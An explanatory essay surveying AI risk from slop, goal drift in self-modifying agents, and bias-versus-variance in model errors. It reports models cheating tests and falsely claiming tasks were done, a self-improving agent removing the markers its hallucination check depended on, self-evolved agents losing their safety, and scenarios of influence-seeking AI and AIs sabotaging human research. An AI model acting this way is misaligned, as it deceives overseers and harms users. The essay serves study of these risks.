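Slop is plausible work that is wrong in ways its users do not notice. According to Kendiukhov's summary, the alignment researcher John Wentworth considers slop a more likely path to human extinction than deliberate scheming by AI. In his scenario, early AI fails to solve the safety problems of stronger AI, but people believe it has and go ahead with building the stronger AI.

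Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, examine how this could happen in a laboratory that automates its alignment research. Each generation of agents helps people estimate the probability that the next generation is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the laboratory deploys the new generation, which then helps assess its successor. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but argue that the estimate could still be disastrously wrong.

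Researchers cannot safely put a powerful system in a position to do great harm and see whether it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can infer about the real system from a good result. That judgement is imprecise, and people may be systematically wrong about it.

Another reason is that pieces of evidence can share a flaw. Suppose a laboratory thinks its new system is as likely to be scheming as not, and gives it ten tests. A safe system always passes, while a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes cut the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets any system pass. Ten passes then leave the probability at about 9%, and a thousand more tests with the same flaw would barely reduce it. (These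 numbers are invented.)

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the others. Agents also make mistakes that a human colleague would not think to look for. An agent might save a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would let the model under test detect the test. Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes, and they can produce more research than people have time to read.

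People wrote the scoring rubric for Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually devise such measures themselves. A hidden flaw in one of these measures would then affect all the research that relied on it.

### Evidence that models oversell their work

Models from early 2026 already produced a lot of misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. Bowkis and colleagues take these figures from the developers' reports. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, but the behaviour appears to get worse as tasks get harder.

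A second AI doesn't reliably catch cheating. Greenblatt used separate copies of the model as reviewers, and misleading write-ups sometimes convinced them even when Greenblatt had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Runs that cheated could look better than honest ones while achieving less. Greenblatt once asked a model to merge several solutions to a task and describe the differences. One solution cheated blatantly, but the model did not clearly flag it, and Greenblatt wasted time on the merged version. When asked directly, the model immediately said there had been cheating.

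This is one researcher's experience with two models, on harder and more unusual tasks than most people give them. Greenblatt doesn't think the models were carrying out a plan of sabotage, and a reply to the essay agrees that current models are very unlikely to be scheming. Greenblatt thinks they behaved this way because training rewarded a collection of habits that make work look successful.

It is unclear whether slop counts as incompetence. A model that admits its omissions as soon as someone asks knows what it left out, which looks more like indifference to the user. But the same model may not know that a careless safety report could lead to the release of a dangerous successor. If it would take more care once it understood that, the larger failure is incompetence. Greenblatt's conversations do not test this, because nobody told the models that anything so serious depended on their answers.

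### Grounds for optimism about automated safety research

Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. Much of the work resembles ordinary science, where experiments and mathematics expose mistakes and people have a good record of judging the work. Laboratories could automate that part first and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest. At the start, they would only have to evaluate work at the level of the best human experts, not superhuman work. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve the problem, since a model that overstates the quality of its work is also a nuisance in drug research or product design.

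Carlsmith thinks incompetence can still be dangerous. A laboratory can repeat a training run ruined by sloppy work, but it may not get a second attempt if that work leaves a critical flaw in the argument that a new system is safe. Some alignment research is also closer to philosophy than to physics, because few experiments can settle disagreements.

Another reply on LessWrong points out that when an AI says a paper is missing an important idea, a person can usually check whether it is right, but they can't check in the same way when it says nothing is missing. A laboratory could therefore confirm every problem its agents reported and still not know how many they had overlooked.

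In April 2026, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that developers would greatly reduce these problems within a year on tasks like the ones in the essay, and a 45% chance that they would almost eliminate them. He thought similar problems were very likely to persist on tasks where human experts often disagree. Reducing the problems on the first kind of task would help most users, but it could also lead a laboratory to trust its AI systems more just as it began to hand over the research that is hardest to check.

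### Catastrophe without a villain

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argues that catastrophe will probably not involve a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators. In the first of his two scenarios, AI becomes extremely good at pursuing whatever people can measure. Trial and error works well for persuading someone to vote for a candidate, because the result is easy to see, but badly for helping that person decide whether the candidate deserves the vote.

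AI systems used in policing, for example, might reduce complaints and make people feel safer, at first by preventing crime and later by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. People would correct the measures for a while, until the systems became too complicated for them to follow. Everyone may never agree at any one time that something has gone wrong, partly because many people really are getting richer.

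In Christiano's second scenario, training produces systems that seek influence and behave well while good behaviour brings them more influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail. Those failures put other systems in conditions that their training did not cover, and the breakdown spreads until people cannot regain control. The breakdown is partly incompetence, but the systems that exploit it are closer to indifferent.

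Critch describes a "production web" in which no single system causes the disaster. Companies adopt software that can do their managers' jobs, and competitors have to follow or fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, too quickly for regulators to understand. They sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they are doing harm. Eventually they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not.

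Critch then retells the story with the engineers losing their jobs before the managers, and it ends the same way. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that continues regardless of who carries out each step. Fixing a single company's system would change little, because competitive pressure would favour another company that behaved as the first had.

Competition alone may not produce this ending. A company whose software served its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient, and it would have no reason to use its profits in ways that killed them. In Critch's story, the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, so the ending seems to require misaligned systems as well as a competitive market. Pollution and other harms to outsiders would remain a problem even if every company served its owners.

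People might also recover from Christiano's first scenario. In a discussion of the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to build better aligned AI and to undo harms such as manipulation by social media. He therefore expected either recovery or a near-total loss of control, with little in between. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

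### When people catch the mistake

The most natural objection to all these scenarios is that people notice incompetence and correct it. When a dangerous fault in a car causes accidents, the manufacturer recalls the car and improves the design. An incompetent system has no reason to hide its mistakes, unlike one pursuing a harmful plan. In most of Kendiukhov's anecdotes, somebody saw the problem and stopped it.

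The objection holds when people can see the failure, survive it with enough control to change the system, and find the cause before it does much more damage. A mistake by one agent with access to one inbox easily meets these conditions, but a false alarm that starts a nuclear war does not.

Developers can also notice a failure without removing its cause. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became so flattering that the company withdrew an update. The essay *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that even afterwards the model was a major driver of delusions and suicides among users. That causal claim is contested, but milder flattery would have been harder to notice than the flattery in the version OpenAI withdrew.

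Aviation is a more encouraging example, though the lesson came from crashes. A reply to Bowkis and colleagues describes aircraft that flew into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what the specification required. Engineers checking the autopilots against that specification would have found nothing wrong, and it took researchers from outside engineering to explain how pilots could lose track of what the automation was doing.

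Christiano points out that if developers are good at fixing minor problems, there may be no medium-sized disasters to persuade governments to act before a very large one. Warnings may also fail to appear because many systems are copies of the same model. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness*, an analysis of groups of similar AI agents, describes how all the agents can make the same mistake with high confidence, and their agreement looks like independent confirmation to the person in charge.

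Slop in safety research is the hardest case for the objection, because the mistake is in the test that should reveal it. Bowkis and colleagues compare this with nineteenth-century physics. Physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, until Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Being wrong for decades did no serious harm. If a laboratory wrongly believes that a powerful successor is safe, it may discover the mistake only after releasing the system.

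A more capable successor may avoid its predecessor's mistake, but only if the faulty ability is among those improved and something detects the mistake. Loosemore's machine repairs itself because it detects a contradiction between what it knows and how it acts. If an agent's safety report contains an error that every reviewer has missed, training counts the report as a success, and nothing pushes the next version to act differently.

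## What self-modification does to a system's goals

Each version of a self-improving system can pass on its goal as well as its mistakes. If nothing changes the goal, a system that cares about people will keep caring about them, and a malicious one will stay malicious. If the goal can change, testing the first version reveals little about the goal of the hundredth. Omohundro expected systems to protect their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions pursue it too.

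### Which agents keep their goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this argument mathematically. Every action in its model has one part that affects the world and another that sets the utility function the agent will use at the next step. The agent can rewrite itself in any way, at any time and without a penalty. How it uses this ability depends on how it values the future.

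A *realistic* agent judges the future by its present utility function and takes into account that its later self will act on whatever function it installs. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent initially chooses optimally, all its later versions will also choose optimally by the original function. It may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but only in ways that are no worse by its present utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict gain. The newer proof also covers agents that modify themselves when they expect neither gain nor loss.

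A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, so its best move is to install a function that gives every outcome the maximum utility. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its own utility function. A hedonistic agent sets the function to 1 for every outcome, and then only has to make sure nobody changes it back. A realistic agent leaves the bug alone because, if it used the bug, its later self would no longer try to win.

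An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function but assumes that rewriting itself won't change how it acts. It therefore rates harmless and ruinous edits equally, and may damage itself by accident.

The theorem about realistic agents applies to any utility function, including *U* = *G* − *w* × *H*. In the hospital example, the hospital's machines are worth 10, the idle ones 9, and the harm is 8. If the developers offered the indifferent system a *w* of 1, it would refuse, because it would then take the idle machines and get 9 instead of 10. A well-informed system with a *w* of 1 would refuse to lower it to 0, because its later self would take the hospital's machines, which it now scores at 2. The malicious system would refuse a *w* of 1 for a similar reason.

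The incompetent system has an out-of-date inventory, and correcting it would help the system achieve its existing goals. A realistic agent therefore has a reason to correct its false beliefs, but it will protect malice and indifference as firmly as it protects concern for others.

Everitt and colleagues recognise that if the designers specify the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to change it. If the designers want the agent to learn better values over time by updating the function, the agent will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. The theorem also leaves another way to cheat. A realistic chess player won't rewrite its goal, but it might rewrite the chess program to report wins.

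It is unclear which of the three a language model most resembles. Everitt and colleagues warn that agents built to maximise reward at every step have an incentive to act hedonistically. But reinforcement learning can also produce a model that values something other than its reward, such as the CoinRun agent that learned to move right.

### Agents that choose imperfectly

No real system chooses perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied four agents, each with one small flaw. The first does not always pick the best action, the second has a slightly wrong utility function, the third has slightly wrong beliefs, and the fourth cares too little about the distant future. Only the first can get steadily worse by modifying itself.

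The explanation lies in how these agents discount the future. At each step an agent can earn between 0 and 1 units of utility, and each step of delay multiplies a unit's value by the discount rate γ. The most it can expect from any point onwards is 1/(1 − γ). Suppose that the agent's choices fall short of the best possible by at most ε, measured from the start. A loss at step *t* has shrunk by a factor of γ^(*t*−1) when the agent looks at it from the start, so the loss can be as large as

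ε / γ^(*t*−1)

without breaking that limit, until it reaches everything the agent could have earned.

If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the most an agent can earn is 10. A careless edit that will lose the agent a whole unit at step 45 counts for less than 0.01 at the start, so the agent may make it. The worst possible loss is about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45, and the full 10 by step 67. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly, and with a γ of 0.99 the same decline takes more than 900 steps.

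If the second and third agents have flaws of 0.01, their losses do not grow, however many times they rewrite themselves. With a γ of 0.9, the agent with the slightly wrong utility function loses at most 0.2 out of 10, and the one with slightly wrong beliefs loses at most about 1.65. Both choose perfectly by their own nearly correct standards, so they never make an edit that looks bad to them.

The growing flaw is a form of incompetence, since the agent's goal and beliefs are fine and only its choices are faulty. But a badly chosen edit can change *w*, so an incompetent system could produce an indifferent or malicious successor. That successor might then choose well enough to keep its new goal.

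Tětek and colleagues calculate the worst case and do not predict that every such agent will reach it. They assume that the agent can make any edit to itself and that nobody corrects the agent. A laboratory that tests each version and discards the bad ones would do better, if its tests can detect the change.

### The arithmetic of versions

A simpler calculation leaves out discounting. Suppose each new version keeps its predecessor's goal with a fixed probability, and a lost goal never comes back. If that probability is 0.99, the chance that the original goal survives 100 versions is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The next table adds cases in which the risk of losing the goal changes from version to version. All the risks are invented.

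| Risk of losing the goal at each version | Chance that it survives 100 versions |
|---|---|
| 1% every time | 0.37 |
| 0.1% every time | 0.90 |
| 5% at first, then halving each time | 0.90 |
| 5% at first, then 5% divided by the version number | 0.77 |
| 0.1% at first, then growing by a twentieth each time | 0.07 |

If the risk halves with each version, the risks never add up to more than 10%, so the goal's chance of survival stays at about 0.90 however many versions follow. If the risk is instead divided by the version number, it shrinks too slowly to stop the chance of survival from falling towards zero. After a million versions, that chance is about 0.49. In the last row, the first step is as safe as in the second row, but the goal almost certainly disappears.

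Whether a self-modifying system keeps its goals depends on whether its skill at preserving them grows as fast as its capability. A more capable system should be better at inspecting its successor, but the successor is also more complicated. If skill and complexity grow together, the risk of losing the goal might stay about the same at each step, and even a small constant risk would eventually destroy the goal.

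This model assumes that a system either keeps a goal or loses it, although a small change in *w* may matter only when the stakes are high. It also leaves out backups, which a laboratory can use to restore an old version if it notices that a newer one has changed.

The calculation also doesn't show which way a goal will change. Random errors could push *w* up or down, but selection favours some values over others. Suppose a laboratory keeps whichever version scores highest on *G* and never measures *H*. In the original hospital decision, a version with a *w* of 1 scores 9, while the indifferent and malicious versions score 10. When the idle machines are faster, the version with a *w* of 1 and the indifferent version score 11, while the malicious one still scores 10. Over both decisions, the indifferent version scores 21 and the others 20. Selection of this kind favours indifference over both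 concern and malice, except in contests where a version can raise its standing by hurting its rivals.

### Would a system refuse to build its successor?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib doubts that a capable system would take these risks. He argues that a stronger successor with a different goal threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that strong AI threatens people.

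An AI that trains a successor with the same rewards may not pass on its own goals, because an AI may not value what its training rewarded. Suppose training rewarded an AI for making paperclips, and it came to value bending metal into the right shape. Its successor, trained with the same rewards, may discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but it would compete with the first AI for metal and use it without bending it. Even exact copies can be rivals, if each wants to bend as much metal as possible itself.

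Salib argues that whether an AI would stop depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities. Seeing the danger seems easiest, since most people can follow the argument. Improving AI beyond the best existing systems is harder, and reliably giving a successor the right goal is harder still. An AI of roughly human ability would therefore see the danger before it could remove it, and would prefer to wait. Salib predicts that progress would level off around that point, "at least if AIs have their way". A few such systems might cooperate to hold back human researchers by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code.

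The argument is weaker for improvements that leave goals alone. Faster processors, better search tools and more accurate records make a system more capable with little risk of changing its goals. Salib accepts that improving only the hardware is relatively safe, though a mind running much faster might develop new priorities. A simple goal may also be easier to carry over than a complicated one. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, whoever makes them, has less to write down and check than an AI that cares about everything people value.

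A system that sees the risk may also decide to take it. Suppose a system can achieve 10 units of its goal by itself. It could instead build a successor that has a 99% chance of keeping the goal and achieving 10.5 units, and a 1% chance of losing the goal and achieving none of it. The expected value of building the successor is 0.99 × 10.5, or about 10.4 units, so the system builds it. If every version faces a similar choice, each will build a successor, and the chance that the goal survives 100 successions is only about 37%. The gamble is still rational by the first system's standards, because if the goal does survive, the 100th successor will achieve more than 130 times as much of it as the first system could alone.

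Now suppose a successor that loses the goal also does 100 units of harm to people. The table compares four systems, each of which builds the successor if doing so scores more than 10. The incompetent system believes the chance of losing the goal is one in 10,000, whatever the actual chance is.

| System | Real risk of 1% | Real risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Well informed (*w* = 1) | Declines, 9.40 | Declines, −0.55 |
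| Incompetent (*w* = 1) | Builds, 10.49 | Builds, 10.49 |
| Indifferent (*w* = 0) | Builds, 10.40 | Declines, 9.45 |
| Malicious (*w* = −1) | Builds, 11.40 | Builds, 19.45 |

If a successor poses a high enough risk, the indifferent system declines to improve itself out of self-interest, as Salib expects. At a lower risk, only the well-informed system that cares about people holds back. Fear of successors could therefore delay the systems that people would most want to see improve, while malicious, indifferent or incompetent systems continue to improve themselves. If the safest developers' systems held back in this way, those of less safe developers might overtake them.

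People can also take the decision away from the system. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August 2026 because staff gave it the work, and a system can help build a successor without wanting one. Salib acknowledges that people could push capabilities past the human level themselves. If a laboratory will replace a system within months anyway, the system protects very little by refusing to help, and it may prefer a successor it has had some chance to influence.

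An experiment on current models suggests that willingness to stop depends heavily on the model. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each could test a new prompt, adopt it and decide when it was finished. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs, whether told to become better, become happier or do as they liked. GPT-4o did so in one of its nine runs. Opus 4.5 usually stopped within three versions, saying that more changes without evidence of a problem would be "dishonest". This reason differs from Salib's, and a new prompt is hardly a threatening successor. GPT-4o is an older model, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro also stopped less consistently than the two Claude models, which were released around the same time. A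 general argument about rational agents is therefore a poor guide to what any one model will do.

### Experiments on self-evolving agents

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) is the first broad experimental study of unintended change in self-improving agents. It covers agents that update their model, memory, tools or workflow (the order of steps in which they do a task). All four kinds behaved unsafely.

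Some of the models that changed their own weights wrote coding problems and then trained on solving them. Their scores on safety tests fell gradually over 200 training steps, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Another agent learned to operate a computer by practising tasks it had failed. It had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before this practice, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

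Memory could have a similar effect without any change to the weights. A coding agent built on a large Qwen model summarised the strategies that had worked for it on ordinary programming tasks. Given these notes, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds. It then granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to please customers, and its safety had collapsed by round 60.

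Shao and colleagues also gave leading models invented past experiences in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one medical case, reassuring patients had worked well in the past, so the agent told someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. On average, the models chose an action that served past ratings at the expense of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases, and they never did so without the memories. The researchers wrote these memories to be tempting, so the figure shows how easily memory can mislead a model but is weak evidence of how often that would happen in use.

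Agents that made their own tools used them unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, with rates ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. When agents adopted outside software, even the best model rejected only 7.3% of the packages in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. Neither result has a baseline from before self-improvement, so they show that the models were careless with tools, but not that self-improvement had made them more careless.

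An optimiser rearranged the steps in an agent's workflow to raise its score on programming tasks. The new workflow made three independent attempts at each task, then picked the best. This seemingly harmless change lowered the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the final step tended to select more detailed answers, and working malicious code is more detailed than a harmless imitation.

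None of these failures looks malicious, since no agent gave up anything to hurt someone. The tool failures are mostly incompetence. Telling one model to check whether outside software was safe raised its rejections from 7.3% to 69%, so it had much of the ability but had not been using it. The memory failures are mixed. Reminding agents that memories were only for reference and that they must decide for themselves cut harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%, and the agents that changed their behaviour seem to have relied too heavily on experience. The rest could have been incompetent or indifferent, and to find out, researchers would have to tell them plainly whom they were about to hurt. In the workflow case, the selection rule was indifferent, because it scored the programming and had no term for harm.

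Attempts to repair the agents restored only part of the safety they had lost. After self-training, one small model gave safe responses 59.5% of the time on a standard test. Extra safety training raised this to 62.75%, which was still below its rate before self-training.

### Comparing an agent with its unchanged twin

An agent that fails after modifying itself might have failed anyway. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each agent with a twin that cannot modify itself. The agents are personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each assistant first does ordinary tasks, during which it may update its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then freeze it and test whether habits that helped in those tasks cause harm elsewhere. They count a failure only if the twin behaves safely and a judge model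 can trace the harm to an earlier update.

In one example, the assistant wrote itself a new rule in response to feedback on an early task. The rule was useful for that task, but in a later one it caused the assistant to disclose access information that the recipient did not need. Its twin withheld the information. Across three recent models, the self-modifying assistants nearly always completed more tasks than their twins, but every model had safety failures with every kind of update.

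The researchers adjusted the tasks to search for such failures, so the results show that these failures can happen, but not how common they are. As in real use, the assistants received feedback on whether they had completed a task, but none on whether they had done it safely. Most of the failures look like incompetence at judging when a rule applies. Das and colleagues found signs of the unsafe behaviour in the assistants' chains of thought, and a monitor that read the chains of thought could prevent much of it with few false alarms. A system that was carefully hiding its aims would probably be harder to catch this way.

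Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts that Stroganov's models wrote for themselves, even in a GPT-4o run that went past 100 versions. These results seem more reassuring, but Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not how the models behaved under them. The weights also never changed, so if one version dropped a value, the same model could restore it in the next. The calculation with 0.99 assumes that a lost goal never returns, which doesn't hold for a frozen model.

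### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are not feasible for practical systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with tests. Its coding agent edits its own Python code, and each new version has to solve programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, rose from 20% to 50%.

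The system keeps an archive of working versions and can build on any of them, so one bad edit doesn't have to ruin every later version. In tests without the archive, bad edits did more lasting damage. The archive protects abilities that the benchmark measures, but a version whose values had changed would stay in it as long as its code still worked.

Two failures from this project are easy to confuse. In the first, when the input to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agent, became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command to run tests, followed by results showing that they had all passed, without running anything. It then explained the imaginary results as if they were real. This looks like incompetence, because the model seems to have lost track of what it had done.

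The second failure came when Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix the first. They inserted markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. A hidden program flagged tool use as invented if the markers appeared in the model's own text. One version reduced the inventions without tampering with the check and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after two edits by removing the code that wrote the markers, so the inventions continued but the program could no longer detect them.

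The researchers call this "objective hacking". The agent had instructions not to change the markers, but it could not see the program that checked for them, and its edit replaced them with a tidier way of recording the same information. It may have ignored the instruction while cleaning up the code, rather than out of indifference or deceit. The selection process would have rewarded the edit whatever the reason for it. A self-improving system can therefore come to evade its overseers without any version intending to, if evasion raises the score. The researchers also found that such hacking was more frequent when the agent could see the checking program, which suggests that some versions do not find it merely by accident.

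### From small loops to large ones

These loops are much smaller than the one that leading laboratories are trying to close. Only the agents that trained their own weights changed their underlying model, and people designed the process that tested and selected new versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit its archive or the rule for choosing which version to build on. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a system would knowingly protect its goals, as a realistic agent should, or whether a goal could survive a hundred rounds of training by successors that nobody fully understands.

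These results show that a loop can erode safety while working as designed, with no attacker and no malicious goal. A score that rewards success but does not measure harm is enough. This mechanism does not depend on small models or short runs. A larger loop would have more skilled supervisors, but they would also have many more edits to check. More of the loop's behaviour would also fall outside what any one test measures.

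Some other systems can edit more of the loop. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can modify even the procedure they use to make modifications. Such a system could improve how it checks its successors, a skill it needs if it is to go through many versions safely. It could also weaken those checks, and if the weaker checks let through versions with higher scores, selection would keep the weaker checks.

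One remedy is to make safety part of what the loop measures. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes monitoring quality and alignment together during recursive self-improvement, and Zhang and colleagues suggest adding safety to the criteria by which new versions compete. They also suggest giving the system a part that it cannot modify and that can halt the rest. That part has to include everything the test relies on. In their own experiment, they hid the checking program from the agent but left the markers in code that it could edit.

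## Whether AI errors are systematic or random

The formula *U* = *G* − *w* × *H* assumes that a system has one goal and one weight on harm, and that both stay the same across attempts. But a real model given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once, or fail in two unrelated ways. If advanced AI mostly fails like this, the idea of a system that persistently pursues the wrong goal describes the danger poorly.

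### The hot mess survey

In 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. People, for example, are clever but pursue inconsistent goals and constantly undermine themselves. He called this the "hot mess" theory and tested it by surveying 14 scientists he knew, none of whom knew the hypothesis. Some of them listed a total of 60 organisms, well-known people, institutions and machine-learning models. Five ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals could explain each one's behaviour.

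In each group that Sohl-Dickstein surveyed (living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models), the entries ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. He concluded that a superintelligent machine was unlikely to pursue a misaligned goal with superhuman consistency. He expected its failures to be more like industrial accidents, and he expected developers to see the incoherence at every stage rather than be surprised by it. He presented the survey as a pilot, and its raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence.

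The strongest replies to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the post that reported the survey, accept the ranking for the sake of argument but deny that it is much evidence about danger. In one reply, amoebas make the same argument about humans. An amoeba is more coherent than a human, because nearly all of the little it can do helps it survive. Yet people kill enormous numbers of amoebas with soap and bleach, mostly without noticing. Incoherence would be reassuring only if someone showed that it grows fast enough to cancel the growth in power.

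Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for this possibility. He suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If total capability doubles while that share falls from 80% to 60%, effective capability still rises by half.

Other replies question what the raters were ranking. An oak tree may seem coherent because it is easy to describe, but unlike a thirsty rat, it can't learn to pull a lever for water. Fame could also distort the ranking of organisations, because an organisation can become well known by being clever or by being coherent. The two qualities could then look opposed among famous organisations even if they were unrelated in general. The survey is better evidence of how people use the word "coherent" than of how a superintelligent system would behave.

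### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers, and the work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They gave models the same questions many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias, in this statistical sense, is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. *Error incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

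error incoherence = variance / error.

Hägele and colleagues' incoherence score is 0 if the model fails in the same way every time and 1 if its errors are random.

For example, a system might answer a four-option question correctly 40% of the time and pick each wrong option 20% of the time. If the right answer is written as (1, 0, 0, 0), the system's average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The bias squared is the squared distance between that average and the right answer, 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. A right answer is at a squared distance of 0.48 from the average and a wrong one at 0.88, so the variance is 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.72. The total error is 1.2, and the error incoherence is 0.72/1.2 = 0.6.

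| How the system answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Right 40% of the time, 20% on each other option | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The best system in the table has the highest error incoherence, while the system that guesses blindly scores only 0.5. On a single question answered this way, error incoherence approaches 1 only if the system is almost always right.

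This squared-error version is called the Brier score. Hägele and colleagues mainly report a version that uses the logarithms of probabilities, but they found the same broad patterns with both. They usually asked the leading models for a probability for each option instead of a single choice, which affects the measured incoherence. A model that reports a 90% chance for the right option and 10% for one wrong option every time has no variance, so its error incoherence is 0, whereas a model that picks the right option nine times in ten scores 0.9.

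The measure has a more natural meaning in programming tasks, where each test either passes or fails. If an agent passes a test in 80% of its runs, the bias squared is 0.2² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the error incoherence is 0.16 / (0.04 + 0.16) = 0.8, the same as the pass rate. Over a large set of equally weighted tests, error incoherence is the chance that an agent that has just failed a test would pass it on another try.

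Two agents might each pass 90% of their tests, but one always fails the same tenth while the other fails a different tenth on each run. The first has an error incoherence of 0, and the second has an error incoherence of 0.9. Rerunning the second agent will usually fix a failure, but rerunning the first will not.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, which were leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025. The tests included GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects. The researchers also used SWE-bench and safety questions, such as whether a model would object to being disconnected, and collected at least 30 attempts at each task.

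The most robust finding was that on every kind of task, variance made up a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. In one extreme example, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

The table shows that better performance can raise error incoherence by itself, but that cannot explain this result, because the models did worse on the questions that took them longer. Question difficulty might explain it, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. Both halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher error incoherence.

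However, telling models to reason for longer, by giving them larger reasoning budgets, improved performance and slightly reduced error incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that models with larger budgets are better at going back and correcting themselves, but the companies have not published enough about how the budgets work to check this.

The effect of model size on incoherence depends on the experiment. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy MMLU questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent on the hardest questions. Part of any rise in incoherence on hard questions may come from models getting better, because a small model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence score of 0, and a larger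 one that sometimes answers correctly must score higher.

Combining attempts reduces variance, as statistical theory predicts. Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias stayed the same. For the system in the table that is right 40% of the time, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.072 and the error incoherence from 0.6 to about 0.13. Averaging is easy with exam questions, but it cannot correct an irreversible action, such as an agent deleting a database.

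### A model trained to be an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also ran a small experiment to test whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue that goal reliably. They wrote a simple optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions, much steeper in some directions than in others. They recorded 20,000 of the program's paths and trained small networks similar to language models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to predict each next step.

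Each network then descended from 4,096 starting points, taking 2,048 steps and using only its own predictions, so errors could build up. As the networks got larger, they got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they reached the right place on average before they could reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of actions.

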